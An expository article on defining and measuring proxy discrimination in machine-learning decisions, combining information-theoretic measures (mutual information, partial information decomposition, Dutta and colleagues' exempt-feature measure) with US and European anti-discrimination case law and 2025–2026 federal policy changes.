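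Suppose the four postcodes are equally common and segregation is complete. The whole postcode determines race, but race leaves two possible postcodes, so d = 1/2. The component "postcode is w₁ or w₂" has d = 1, while "postcode is w₁ or b₁" has d = 0. The one-way information I(U;S) is one bit for both the whole postcode and the component "w₁ or w₂", so it can't distinguish a feature that encodes race along with other information from a component equivalent to race. Datta and colleagues argue that this distinction matters in practice because, with enough features, the inputs taken together will predict almost any attribute, and banning everything that predicts S in one direction would rule out most machine learning.

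To measure influence, an analyst takes an applicant, keeps all their data, but replaces the component's value with the value for another applicant chosen at random. Influence is the probability that the decision changes:

ι = Pr[ decision with own U ≠ decision with another person's U ]

If the bank lends to everyone in w₁ and w₂ and nobody else, a random swap changes the decision half the time, so ι = 0.5. If the bank also requires a high income, which half the applicants in every postcode have, ι falls to 0.25. A component counts as proxy use when d is at least ε and ι is at least δ, where the analyst has to choose both thresholds.

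Datta and colleagues deleted gender from the census income data and trained a decision tree to predict high incomes, which they treated as loan approvals. The detection program searched every component of the tree. The test at the top, which every applicant passes through, was on relationship status, and it had both a substantial association with gender and a large influence on the tree's predictions. The possible values of relationship status include "husband" and "wife", so the data still contained information about gender after the gender column was deleted.

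The program only finds candidate proxy uses. Datta and colleagues leave it to a human judge, their "normative judgment oracle", to decide whether each one is acceptable. They trained another tree on 125 Japanese credit applications, again without gender. Its decisions had an association of only 0.005 with gender, while its top test, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. Lenders have an obvious reason to ask about joblessness, and Datta and colleagues suggest that business necessity could excuse its use. Both associations are small for a sample of 125, in which two unrelated yes/no variables would have an association of at least 0.003 on average by chance.

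Datta and colleagues base their definition on how a program is written, so two models that make identical decisions for every applicant can get different verdicts. They prove that they cannot avoid this. Suppose one program reads an applicant's sex, uses it to scramble an unrelated yes/no answer, and then unscrambles the answer and outputs it. A second program outputs the same answer directly. Any definition based only on how inputs map to outputs must treat the two programs alike, so it has to either ignore the first program's explicit use of sex or find a proxy in the second, whose only input is unrelated to sex. Because Datta and colleagues' definition depends on the code, a programmer can rewrite the code to hide a proxy. They acknowledge that their method doesn't cover deliberate evasion.

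Tschantz raises a different objection, using the example of a gym with sex-segregated locker rooms, where the locker room a customer uses is a perfect two-way proxy for sex. If an app uses the locker room to predict which exit the customer will leave by, this counts as proxy use of sex under the definition, although the app needs only the customer's location. The measures don't include the target, so they cannot show whether a component helps predict it because of S or for some other reason, and the human judge has to work that out.

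### Causal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as a variable that the sensitive attribute S influences and that the analyst has decided should not affect the prediction. Examples include names, visual features and languages. The paper separates proxies from S because an experiment can change the name on a CV but not a person's race.

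A model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to one value or another makes no difference to the distribution of predictions:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the analyst sets P to a value by intervention instead of observing people who already have that value. Whatever P normally influences then changes with it. In their influence test, Datta and colleagues instead hold the model's other inputs fixed.

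The difference matters when a proxy has affected the other features. Suppose S is ethnicity, P is an applicant's name and X is years of work experience. Some earlier employers screened on names, so the name affected the experience. In a linear version,

X = αS + βP + noise and Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X.

Setting P to p shifts the prediction by (λ₁ + λ₂β)p. Deleting the name from the model sets λ₁ to zero, but the λ₂β part remains because names still affect the prediction through experience. Removing the effect completely requires λ₁ = −λ₂β, so the model must use the name as an input. If a foreign-sounding name has reduced applicants' experience by a year, the model adds back the points for that year. An American or British lawyer might well object that this correction itself treats applicants differently by ethnicity.

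After this correction, Ŷ still contains λ₂αS, so the predictions can carry information about ethnicity. Kilbertus and colleagues call this definition "benevolent" because it forbids only the routes that run through a named proxy. Their "skeptic" view forbids every route from S to the prediction except those the analyst accepts as legitimate. They prove that, under this view, no criterion computed from the joint distribution can settle in general whether a forbidden route exists, because different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution. This result applies to mutual information, which is computed entirely from the joint distribution.

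A causal definition needs a causal model, which is often the hardest thing to get. It can also miss things that people would ordinarily call proxies. Tschantz mentions Walmart, where willingness to gather shopping carts could help an employer pick workers with low health costs. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. If low health costs are the sensitive attribute, cart-gathering is not downstream of it and so cannot be a proxy as Kilbertus and colleagues define the term. Cart-gathering is downstream of health, so it could be a proxy if health were the sensitive attribute instead, but then the classification depends on how the analyst describes the attribute.

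### Features that are useful because they reveal S

The remaining element, capacity-induced use, is the core of a legal definition in Prince and Schwarcz (2020), *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They count a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it harms that group disproportionately.

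Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. The price increase also mainly affects African Americans, but they say it is probably not proxy discrimination by race, because race is not what makes membership predictive.

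Their test is to control for the attribute. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably cease to predict claims. If it knew each applicant's race, membership would predict claims about as well as before. In the notation used here, with X as membership and Y as claims, X is a pure proxy for S when

I(X;Y|S) = 0 while I(S;Y|X) > 0.

The sickle-cell test has the reverse pattern with respect to race, so Prince and Schwarcz's definition gives the intuitive answer without a human judge. It can do this because it includes the target, as Kraemer and colleagues' definition does.

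Real features seldom predict an outcome for only one reason. A postcode may predict insurance claims partly because of local crime and partly because of race. In an omitted-variable test, an auditor fits the model with and without S (here, race) and sees whether the weight on the postcode falls when S is included. If it falls by a third, the postcode is a partial proxy, and Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" would cover it. But the result can depend on the fitting method. Tschantz considers two features that are exact copies of each other. Ridge regression, a method that favours small weights, gives either one a weight of 1 on its own and 0.5 when both are present. An auditor would therefore conclude that whichever feature they started with was a proxy for the other.

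Prince and Schwarcz mainly argue that this kind of discrimination no longer requires a motive. The classic American case was redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mostly black areas in order to avoid black customers. A learning algorithm can produce the same result by minimising prediction errors. If S predicts the target in a way that no permitted feature measures directly, a model trained without S will tend to use features that reveal it, and if the obvious ones are banned, it will tend to use less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz call this outcome "virtually inevitable", which is a fair description of a model with thousands of features but too strong as a general statement, since the remaining data may hold too little information about S.

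### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of the two main branches of American discrimination law, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It covers a decision rule that takes S as an input, even when S predicts the target. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a pension plan that charged women more than men because women live longer on average, which nobody disputed.

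Disparate treatment can also cover a proxy, if the decision-maker chose it as a proxy. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension would have vested. Vesting depended on years of service, which correlate with age. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not in itself age discrimination, because age and years of service are "analytically distinct", but that it is age discrimination if the employer assumes the correlation and uses service to target older workers. The correlation is equally strong in both situations and only the employer's reason differs, so this form of disparate treatment is close to the intentional version of capacity-induced use.

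Disparate impact requires no intent and goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. If the two groups were the same size, the mutual information between race and having a diploma would be 0.05 bits. The company lost because it couldn't show that having a diploma was related to doing the jobs well.

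Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. A claim has three stages. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose.

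The absence of an overall racial gap, I(Ŷ;S) = 0, doesn't protect an employer if one step in the process carries information about race. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates for promotion passed a written test, against about 80% of white candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the black candidates who had failed the test sue, because the statute protects individuals and the test had excluded them. Tschantz notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had a policy of bringing only cases that also showed a bottom-line disparity. Private plaintiffs can sue without showing one.

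The business necessity test is hard to apply to machine learning. A trained model relies on features that predict the target, so if "job related" means "correlated with performance on the job", any reasonably accurate model passes. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz think disparate impact law cannot police proxy discrimination by AI. Tschantz also reports a stricter reading by Grimmelmann and Westreich, under which an employer must show that its model's scores *explain* performance and that the model is not simply detecting race. The sickle-cell test would pass easily under that reading, but an unexplained mixture of a thousand features would not.

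Employers also risk liability when they try to avoid a disparate impact. New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters because too few minority candidates had qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and that fear of a disparate impact claim could excuse it only if the city had strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer who adjusts a model to reduce I(Ŷ;S) should expect a similar argument.

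### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. By late 2026 the agencies had largely complied. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services has also issued a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

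Lenders face less federal scrutiny as well. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission, like other agencies, had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged those changes in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

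The most legally ambitious change came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office argued that the guidelines impose liability for effects alone and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It would keep disparate impact only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, while a worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Under that standard, almost any model that predicts better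 than chance would be lawful, whatever information it carries about race.

The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute the Justice Department's reasoning, arguing that the office mischaracterised how the standard of proof works and misread the statute's text and purpose. The abstract of their essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

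None of these steps repeals a statute. Disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, and workers can still bring claims themselves unless the courts adopt the Justice Department's view. But for schools, hospitals and transport bodies that receive federal money, the ban on disparate impact was in agency regulations under Title VI, another part of the Civil Rights Act. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. When an agency rescinds them, little is left of the federal disparate impact claim under Title VI.

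### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union and United Kingdom law make a similar distinction in different terms. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion can be justified. To justify it, the defendant must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, or "appropriate and necessary" means in the EU directives.

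A defendant can't justify direct discrimination, with a few exceptions, chiefly for age. So if a court treats a proxy as the characteristic itself, the defendant usually can't justify relying on it.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free while he paid 75 pence. The council meant to help pensioners and did not intend to disadvantage men. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex. The statutory pension age depended on sex, so a rule based on it also depended on sex.

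*Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018) had the opposite outcome. A bakery in Northern Ireland refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court held that this was not direct discrimination by sexual orientation. The bakers objected to the message and would have refused it to anyone, and people of every orientation support gay marriage. Support for gay marriage surely carries information about sexual orientation, but the two do not correspond exactly.

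The EU's Court of Justice has treated a criterion as direct discrimination when it can affect only one group. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women could be refused on that ground. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of pregnancy under Title VII in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), although the correlation between pregnancy and sex was the same in both jurisdictions. Congress overrode that decision by statute two years later.

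Using an inexact proxy can also be direct discrimination if the defendant adopted it because of the protected characteristic. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. Some people in the district were not Roma, including the shopkeeper who complained. The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and left the national court to decide whether it had. If it had not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination.

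In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers whose driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few associated countries. Country of birth is a strong predictor of ethnic origin, but the court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. It said that birthplace alone does not establish ethnic origin, and that the rule had not been shown to put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

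### Exact correspondence and bits

The natural way to formalize "exact correspondence" is H(S|X) = 0, which means that knowing the feature X removes all uncertainty about the group S, but the cases don't fit this condition well.

In the swimming pool case, suppose 6% of each sex are aged 60 to 64 and another 19% are older. Then 25% of women and 19% of men have reached pension age. With equal numbers of women and men, knowing whether someone has reached pension age gives 0.004 bits about their sex. If X is pension status, H(S|X) is therefore 0.996 bits, almost the maximum. Pension status matches sex exactly only among people aged 60 to 64, where every woman qualifies and no man does. Once age is known, entitlement gives 0.06 bits about sex, averaged over all ages. The direct measure, I(Ŷ;S|X) > 0 with age as X, therefore translates *James* better. Entitlement still depended on sex among people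 of the same age, because the rule used sex as an input.

Pregnancy does not satisfy H(S|X) = 0 either. If half the applicants for a job are women and 4% of those women are pregnant, pregnancy carries 0.020 bits about sex, and the two-way score of Datta and colleagues is 0.02. A pregnant applicant is certainly a woman, but knowing that an applicant is not pregnant reveals almost nothing about their sex. In *Dekker*, the uncertainty about S is zero only for pregnancy, the value that attracts the worse treatment. The value "wife" in the census data is similar. A model that marked wives down would single out women, however little relationship status revealed about everyone else.

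A feature can determine a protected attribute exactly, so that H(S|X) = 0, without being a proxy for it. Each account number at a bank belongs to one customer, so in the bank's records it determines the holder's sex, race and every other recorded attribute, as any unique label would. This becomes a problem only if the model uses the numbers to sort people by sex, and then the component to examine is the one that does the sorting.

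For indirect discrimination a numerical threshold would be more natural, and American regulators do have one. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", from 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 80% corresponds to very different amounts of information, depending on how selective the employer is. With two groups of equal size:

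| Selection rates | Ratio | Gap, percentage points | I(Ŷ;S), bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 80% | 0.80 | 20 | 0.108 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and American courts also look at statistical significance, often using two or three standard deviations as a guide. Significance depends on the number of applicants. Selection rates of 50% and 40% differ by one standard deviation among 100 applicants and by about three among 1,000, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits in both cases. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court declined to adopt any rigid mathematical formula.

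European courts have also been reluctant to set a fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith*, the British government had limited protection against unfair dismissal to people with two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. If the two groups are the same size, the mutual information between sex and meeting the condition is also 0.007 bits. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that the difference did not look considerable on its face, but that a smaller difference could count if it persisted for long enough. A majority of the House of Lords then found that this one had persisted, but held that the government had justified it. In data protection law, the Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if they can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, but has set no threshold for how well they must do so, according to *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation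 and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024).

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that American lawmakers develop caps on "permissible proxy power" over time, as courts and developers learn more about what different variables can do. Such a cap would give developers a definite target. But a single limit on the number of bits a feature carries about S would rank the clearest cases in the wrong order. The sickle-cell test in the example above carries about ten times as much information about race as the pension-age rule at the Eastleigh pool carried about sex.

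## Legitimate features and hidden dependence: thought experiments and an impossibility theorem

A fire department has good reason to test whether applicants can carry a person out of a burning building, even if more men than women pass. Under a limit on I(Ŷ;S), the test would still count against the department. In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) call a feature exempt if the job or the law justifies its use despite its correlation with S. They look for a measure of how much of a model's dependence on S the exempt features cannot explain.

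The model may use other features too. If 60% of applicants pass the exempt test and the employer can interview only 10%, the employer needs another way to choose among them. But the other features should not add any dependence on S of their own.

Dutta and colleagues take the list of exempt features, E, as given. They then consider a series of candidate measures and, for each one, construct an example in which it gives the wrong answer.

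### Plain and conditional information

The first candidate measure is I(Ŷ;S). Suppose an employer ranks programmers by the sum of a coding test, which is exempt, and an aptitude test, which is not. Each test measures a different skill worth 0 or 1 point, and half of the men and half of the women have each skill. One of the tests also gives every man an extra point. The mutual information I(Ŷ;S) between the total score and sex is then 0.31 bits, whichever test gives the extra point. But the dependence is exempt only if it comes from the coding test, so I(Ŷ;S) cannot be the right measure.

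This pair of examples follows a longer paper by the same team, *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020). That paper also uses the pair to argue against separation as a fairness criterion, because a model can satisfy separation by reproducing biased past scores.

Conditional mutual information, I(Ŷ;S|E), does distinguish the two cases. Among people with the same coding score, the total varies only with the aptitude score. If the extra point is in the coding test, the total carries no further information about sex, so I(Ŷ;S|E) is zero. If it is in the aptitude test, I(Ŷ;S|E) is 0.5 bits.

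Conditioning can also expose masked discrimination, where S influences individual decisions but has no overall statistical association with them. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a company advertises expensive housing to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the population.

| Group | Recorded income | Sees the advertisement |
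| --- | --- | --- |
| White | High | Yes |
| White | Low | No |
| Black | High | No |
| Black | Low | Yes |

Half of each group sees the advertisement, so I(Ŷ;S) = 0. But anyone who knows a person's income can work out their race from whether they saw it. With income as the exempt feature, I(Ŷ;S|E) is therefore one bit. Black people with high incomes lose out because they don't see the advertisement, and the black people who do see it can't afford the housing.

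The dependence is completely hidden only because exactly half of each group has a high income. If 60% of each group did, the advertisement would reach 60% of white people and 40% of black people, and the mutual information without conditioning would be 0.029 bits.

Conditioning can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a knowledge test gives every man an extra point, and a model that knows each applicant's sex subtracts it again. The model then passes exactly the people who have the knowledge, who make up half of each sex. Among applicants who scored 1 on the test, the women have the knowledge and the men don't, so the model passes all the women and none of the men. Half of all applicants score 1, so I(Ŷ;S|E) is 0.5 bits, the same as for the employer with the biased aptitude test.

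Dutta and colleagues regard this model as free of discrimination because it is counterfactually fair, meaning that no applicant's result would change if their sex were different and everything that sex does not influence stayed the same. In another example from *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, a company ignores the biased test and judges skill from samples of applicants' code. This model never uses sex, so the legal objection to adjusting scores by group does not arise, but I(Ŷ;S|E) is still 0.5 bits.

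### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The false alarm arises because I(Ŷ;S|E) includes information that the decision and the exempt features reveal only in combination. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, separates this from the rest. It divides the information that two variables A and B carry about S into four parts:

- unique information in A that B does not contain, Uni(S:A\B);
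- unique information in B that A does not contain, Uni(S:B\A);
- redundant information, Red, which either variable provides alone;
- synergistic information, Syn, which only the two together provide.

Three identities connect these parts to ordinary mutual information:

I(S;A,B) = Uni(S:A\B) + Uni(S:B\A) + Red + Syn

I(S;A) = Uni(S:A\B) + Red

I(S;A|B) = Uni(S:A\B) + Syn

Suppose S consists of three independent coin tosses, S₁, S₂ and S₃. A contains S₁, S₂ and a scrambled copy of S₃, where a separate coin toss N determines whether the copy is flipped. B contains S₂ and N. A has one bit of unique information, which is S₁. The redundant bit is S₂, since both A and B contain it. The synergistic bit is S₃, because recovering it takes both the scrambled copy and N. B has no unique information, so the parts add up to three bits.

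The identities leave one part to define. Dutta and colleagues use a 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues:

Uni(S:A\B) = min I_Q(S;A|B)

The minimum runs over every joint distribution Q in which A and B each have their true relationship with S. Only the relationship between A and B may vary. The idea is that unique information should depend on how well each variable predicts S by itself. It is zero exactly when adding random noise to B can produce a variable that is related to S just as A is. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* traces this result to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

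This suggests Uni(S:Ŷ\E), the unique information in the decision, as the next candidate. When the coding test has the extra point, the employer's total is the coding score plus unrelated noise from the aptitude test, so the unique information is correctly zero. It is also zero for the model that subtracts the extra point from the knowledge test, because unique information can never exceed I(Ŷ;S) and that model's decisions are independent of sex. The 0.5 bits that caused the false alarm are all synergistic.

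But the housing advertisement has I(Ŷ;S) = 0 too, so its unique information is also zero, and this candidate misses masked discrimination completely.

Unique information can also miss ordinary proxy discrimination. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another pass an exempt test, but the employer ignores the test and hires by postcode, which also selects 60% and 40%. Test results and postcodes are unrelated within each group. Because the test has the same statistical relationship with S as the hiring decision does, the definition counts all 0.029 bits as redundant and none as unique, even though the employer ignored the test. Conditional information gives 0.028 bits. Dutta and colleagues recommend unique information as a conservative estimate that never raises a false alarm when S has no influence, but here it misses all of the dependence that hiring by postcode creates.

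### Following the causal paths

Another approach is to use a causal model to change S only along the paths that avoid the exempt features and see whether the decision changes. In the housing advertisement example it does, because the company uses race directly.

The counterexample again involves a coding test that gives men an extra point. This time a second test, which is not exempt, measures skill without bias. The employer subtracts the second score from the first. Only the extra point remains, so the employer hires every man and no woman. Sex affects only the coding test, which is exempt, so every causal path from sex to the decision runs through an exempt feature and the path-based measure is zero.

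Dutta and colleagues argue that this employer's discrimination is not fully exempt, because the coding test alone could not have produced it. The coding score carries 0.5 bits of information about sex and the decision carries one bit, so the other half bit required the second test. The arithmetic seems right to me, and the conclusion fits the reason for the exemption, which was to let the employer select for coding skill.

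### The proposed measure

Dutta and colleagues combine the causal and statistical approaches. Let L stand for all the background factors that S does not affect, such as skill. For each group, one can list the decisions that its members would receive under every possible value of L. Call this list W. If S has no influence on decisions, the list is the same for every group. The measure of non-exempt discrimination is

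M = Uni(S:W\E) − Uni(S:W\(Ŷ,E)) = I(W;Ŷ|E).

They want any such measure to have four properties:

1. It is zero if all the features are exempt.
2. It is positive if the decision has unique information about S that the exempt features lack.
3. It is positive for the housing advertisement, but zero whenever Ŷ and S are independent given E.
4. It is zero if S has no causal influence on the decision.

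With two groups, if S influences anyone's decision, the groups have different lists, so W identifies the group and M equals I(Ŷ;S|E). Otherwise M is zero. All four properties follow easily from this. The published proof of the second property for more than two groups has a gap. It replaces the actual decision with one based on freshly drawn background factors and assumes that M stays the same, but in the housing example this replacement changes M from one bit to zero.

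The total discrimination, I(S;W), consists of a visible part, I(Ŷ;S), and a masked part, which is the rest. Each part has a non-exempt and an exempt share. In the visible part, the unique information is non-exempt and the redundant information is exempt. In the masked part, M minus the unique information is non-exempt and the remainder is exempt. The values in bits for the examples so far are as follows.

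| Example | Visible, exempt | Visible, non-exempt | Masked, exempt | Masked, non-exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding test has the extra point | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Aptitude test has the extra point | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Housing advertisement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model subtracts the extra point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer isolates the extra point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, half a bit oddly counts as exempt even though the exempt test is unbiased. This happens because masking by non-exempt features is excused under the third property. Dutta and colleagues had in mind a company that shows an advertisement when a person's race matches a coin toss. Everyone has the same chance of seeing it, so this is hardly discrimination. But if income is not exempt, the formula treats it like the coin, and M for the housing advertisement falls from one bit to zero.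 Declaring income a legitimate feature therefore *increases* the measured discrimination.

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* corrects this. It adds two requirements: with no exempt features, the measure must equal the total, and exempting more features must never increase it. The new total is I(Ŷ;S|L), and the new measure is

M* = min Uni((S,L₁) : (Ŷ,L₂) \ E),

where the minimum runs over all ways of dividing the background factors into two sets, L₁ and L₂. Roughly, L₁ holds the factors that already obscure S within the exempt features, and L₂ holds those that obscure it later. For the biased aptitude test, M* is one bit, so nothing is exempt.

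The revision also removes a jump in the first measure. Suppose the model that subtracts men's extra point makes an exception for one randomly chosen applicant in a thousand, passing that applicant only if he is a man. M rises from zero to 0.49 bits, while M* is at most 0.001 bits. However, M* counts the coin toss as fully discriminatory, because a coin and an income level can play identical roles in a causal model. Dutta and colleagues leave open how to let a user decide which masks are acceptable.

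### Why observed data cannot settle the matter

Both versions of the measure require a causal model. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed only from the joint distribution of S, the features and the decisions can have all the desired properties.

The proof relies on two situations that produce the same data, and the housing table can describe both. In the first, the income records are accurate. The company masks its discrimination by race, so the third property requires a positive value.

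In the second situation, a clerical error has reversed the income records of every black person, so that "low" means high. The company knows this and uses race to correct the records. It shows the advertisement to everyone whose true income is high. A black person with a high income would still see it if they were white, because their record would then read "high". Race has no influence on who sees the advertisement, so the fourth property requires a value of zero.

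The table is the same in both situations, so any measure computed from it has the same value in both. It therefore cannot be positive in one and zero in the other, which completes the proof.

Both companies run the same program, which compares race with recorded income. They differ only in how the income records came about, so neither more data nor access to the model would help.

The theorem depends on the exact wording of the third property. In the conference version, Dutta and colleagues say only that a measure "may" be positive when discrimination is masked. Unique information, which can be computed from observed data, satisfies this weaker condition and the other three properties. The extended version requires the measure to be positive for the housing advertisement, and the proof depends on this requirement.

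The difficulty does not depend on high and low incomes being equally common. Suppose 60% of each group has a high recorded income, and the company follows the same rule. If the records are accurate, changing anyone's race would reverse the decision about that person. But the records might contain an error, so that "high" covers the top 60% of white people by true income but the bottom 60% of black people. The advertisement then reaches the top 60% of white people and the top 40% of black people, so race matters only for the 20% of people between those two cutoffs. The data are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether race affects everyone or only this 20%.

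An auditor without a causal model therefore has to choose between unique information, which misses masked discrimination, and conditional information, which can raise false alarms. Dutta and colleagues also suggest conditioning on E together with other features that might be masking S. This can expose more hidden discrimination, but choosing those features well takes some causal knowledge.

### The job-advertising simulation

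Dutta and colleagues tested conditional information as a training penalty on simulated data. A model decides who sees an advertisement for an editorial job that requires good English. S is whether someone is a native speaker, which half the people are. The model has three features:

- a score for online writing samples, which is exempt and on average one point higher for native speakers;
- a score for browsing history, which is also one point higher for native speakers but is not exempt;
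- a score for living nearby, which is unrelated to S.

Each score includes independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. In the historical data, people were selected if their three scores added up to at least 1.

The team trained one logistic regression with no fairness penalty, one with a penalty on I(Ŷ;S), and one with a penalty on I(Ŷ;S|E). They approximated mutual information as −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between Ŷ and S. For the conditional penalty, they sorted people into bins by writing score and averaged over the bins. The table gives their average results over 100 runs. The last two columns follow from the reported weights. The "remaining shift" is how many standard deviations being a native speaker adds to the model's score among people with the same writing score.

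| Penalty and its weight | Writing | Browsing | Nearby | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap, points | Remaining shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% | 44 | 0.71 |
| Plain, 4 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 81.1% | 21 | 0.27 |
| Plain, 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% | 6 | 0.07 |
| Conditional, 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.91 | 89.6% | 34 | 0.36 |
| Conditional, 10 | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% | 25 | 0.01 |

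The plain penalty reduces the gap perversely. The model still gives writing and browsing equal weight, but it gives proximity so much more that many good writers lose their place to people who live nearby. The conditional penalty shifts weight from browsing to writing, as intended, but it also increases the weight on proximity.

At a penalty weight of 4, the model with the conditional penalty is 8.5 percentage points more accurate, but it also depends more on S by both measures in the table. It is fairer to compare the two models with about 81% accuracy, because the same weight does not produce the same amount of fairness under both penalties. Their selection-rate gaps are similar, at 21 and 25 points, but the conditional penalty almost eliminates the influence of browsing history, as it is designed to do, while the plain penalty leaves a shift of 0.27. Some loss of accuracy is intended,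 because accuracy here measures agreement with past selections that themselves relied on browsing history.

Dutta and colleagues later trained neural networks in four simulated settings and measured the true non-exempt discrimination with M*. In one setting, past advertisements for an editor's job went to people who scored high on both writing and political fit with the newspaper, and also to people who scored low on both, which masked the political selection. The plain and unique-information penalties made little difference to this masked discrimination, but the conditional penalty reduced it. In another setting, the past decisions were unbiased and there was almost no discrimination to remove. There, the conditional penalty cut accuracy substantially and slightly increased the true non-exempt discrimination, which shows that training against false alarms can do harm.

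### Rival definitions of the decomposition

The split between exempt and non-exempt dependence relies on one of several definitions of unique information. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain that the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so it needs a further definition. Researchers have proposed many, based on partly incompatible assumptions. Most apply only to discrete variables, which makes them hard to use with continuous ones such as credit scores and incomes.

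In *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024) found that no earlier definition satisfied all of the field's axioms and commonly requested properties, and proposed one that does. To find the unique information in Ŷ, their method replaces each person's decision with one drawn at random from their group's decisions, then computes the conditional information given E.

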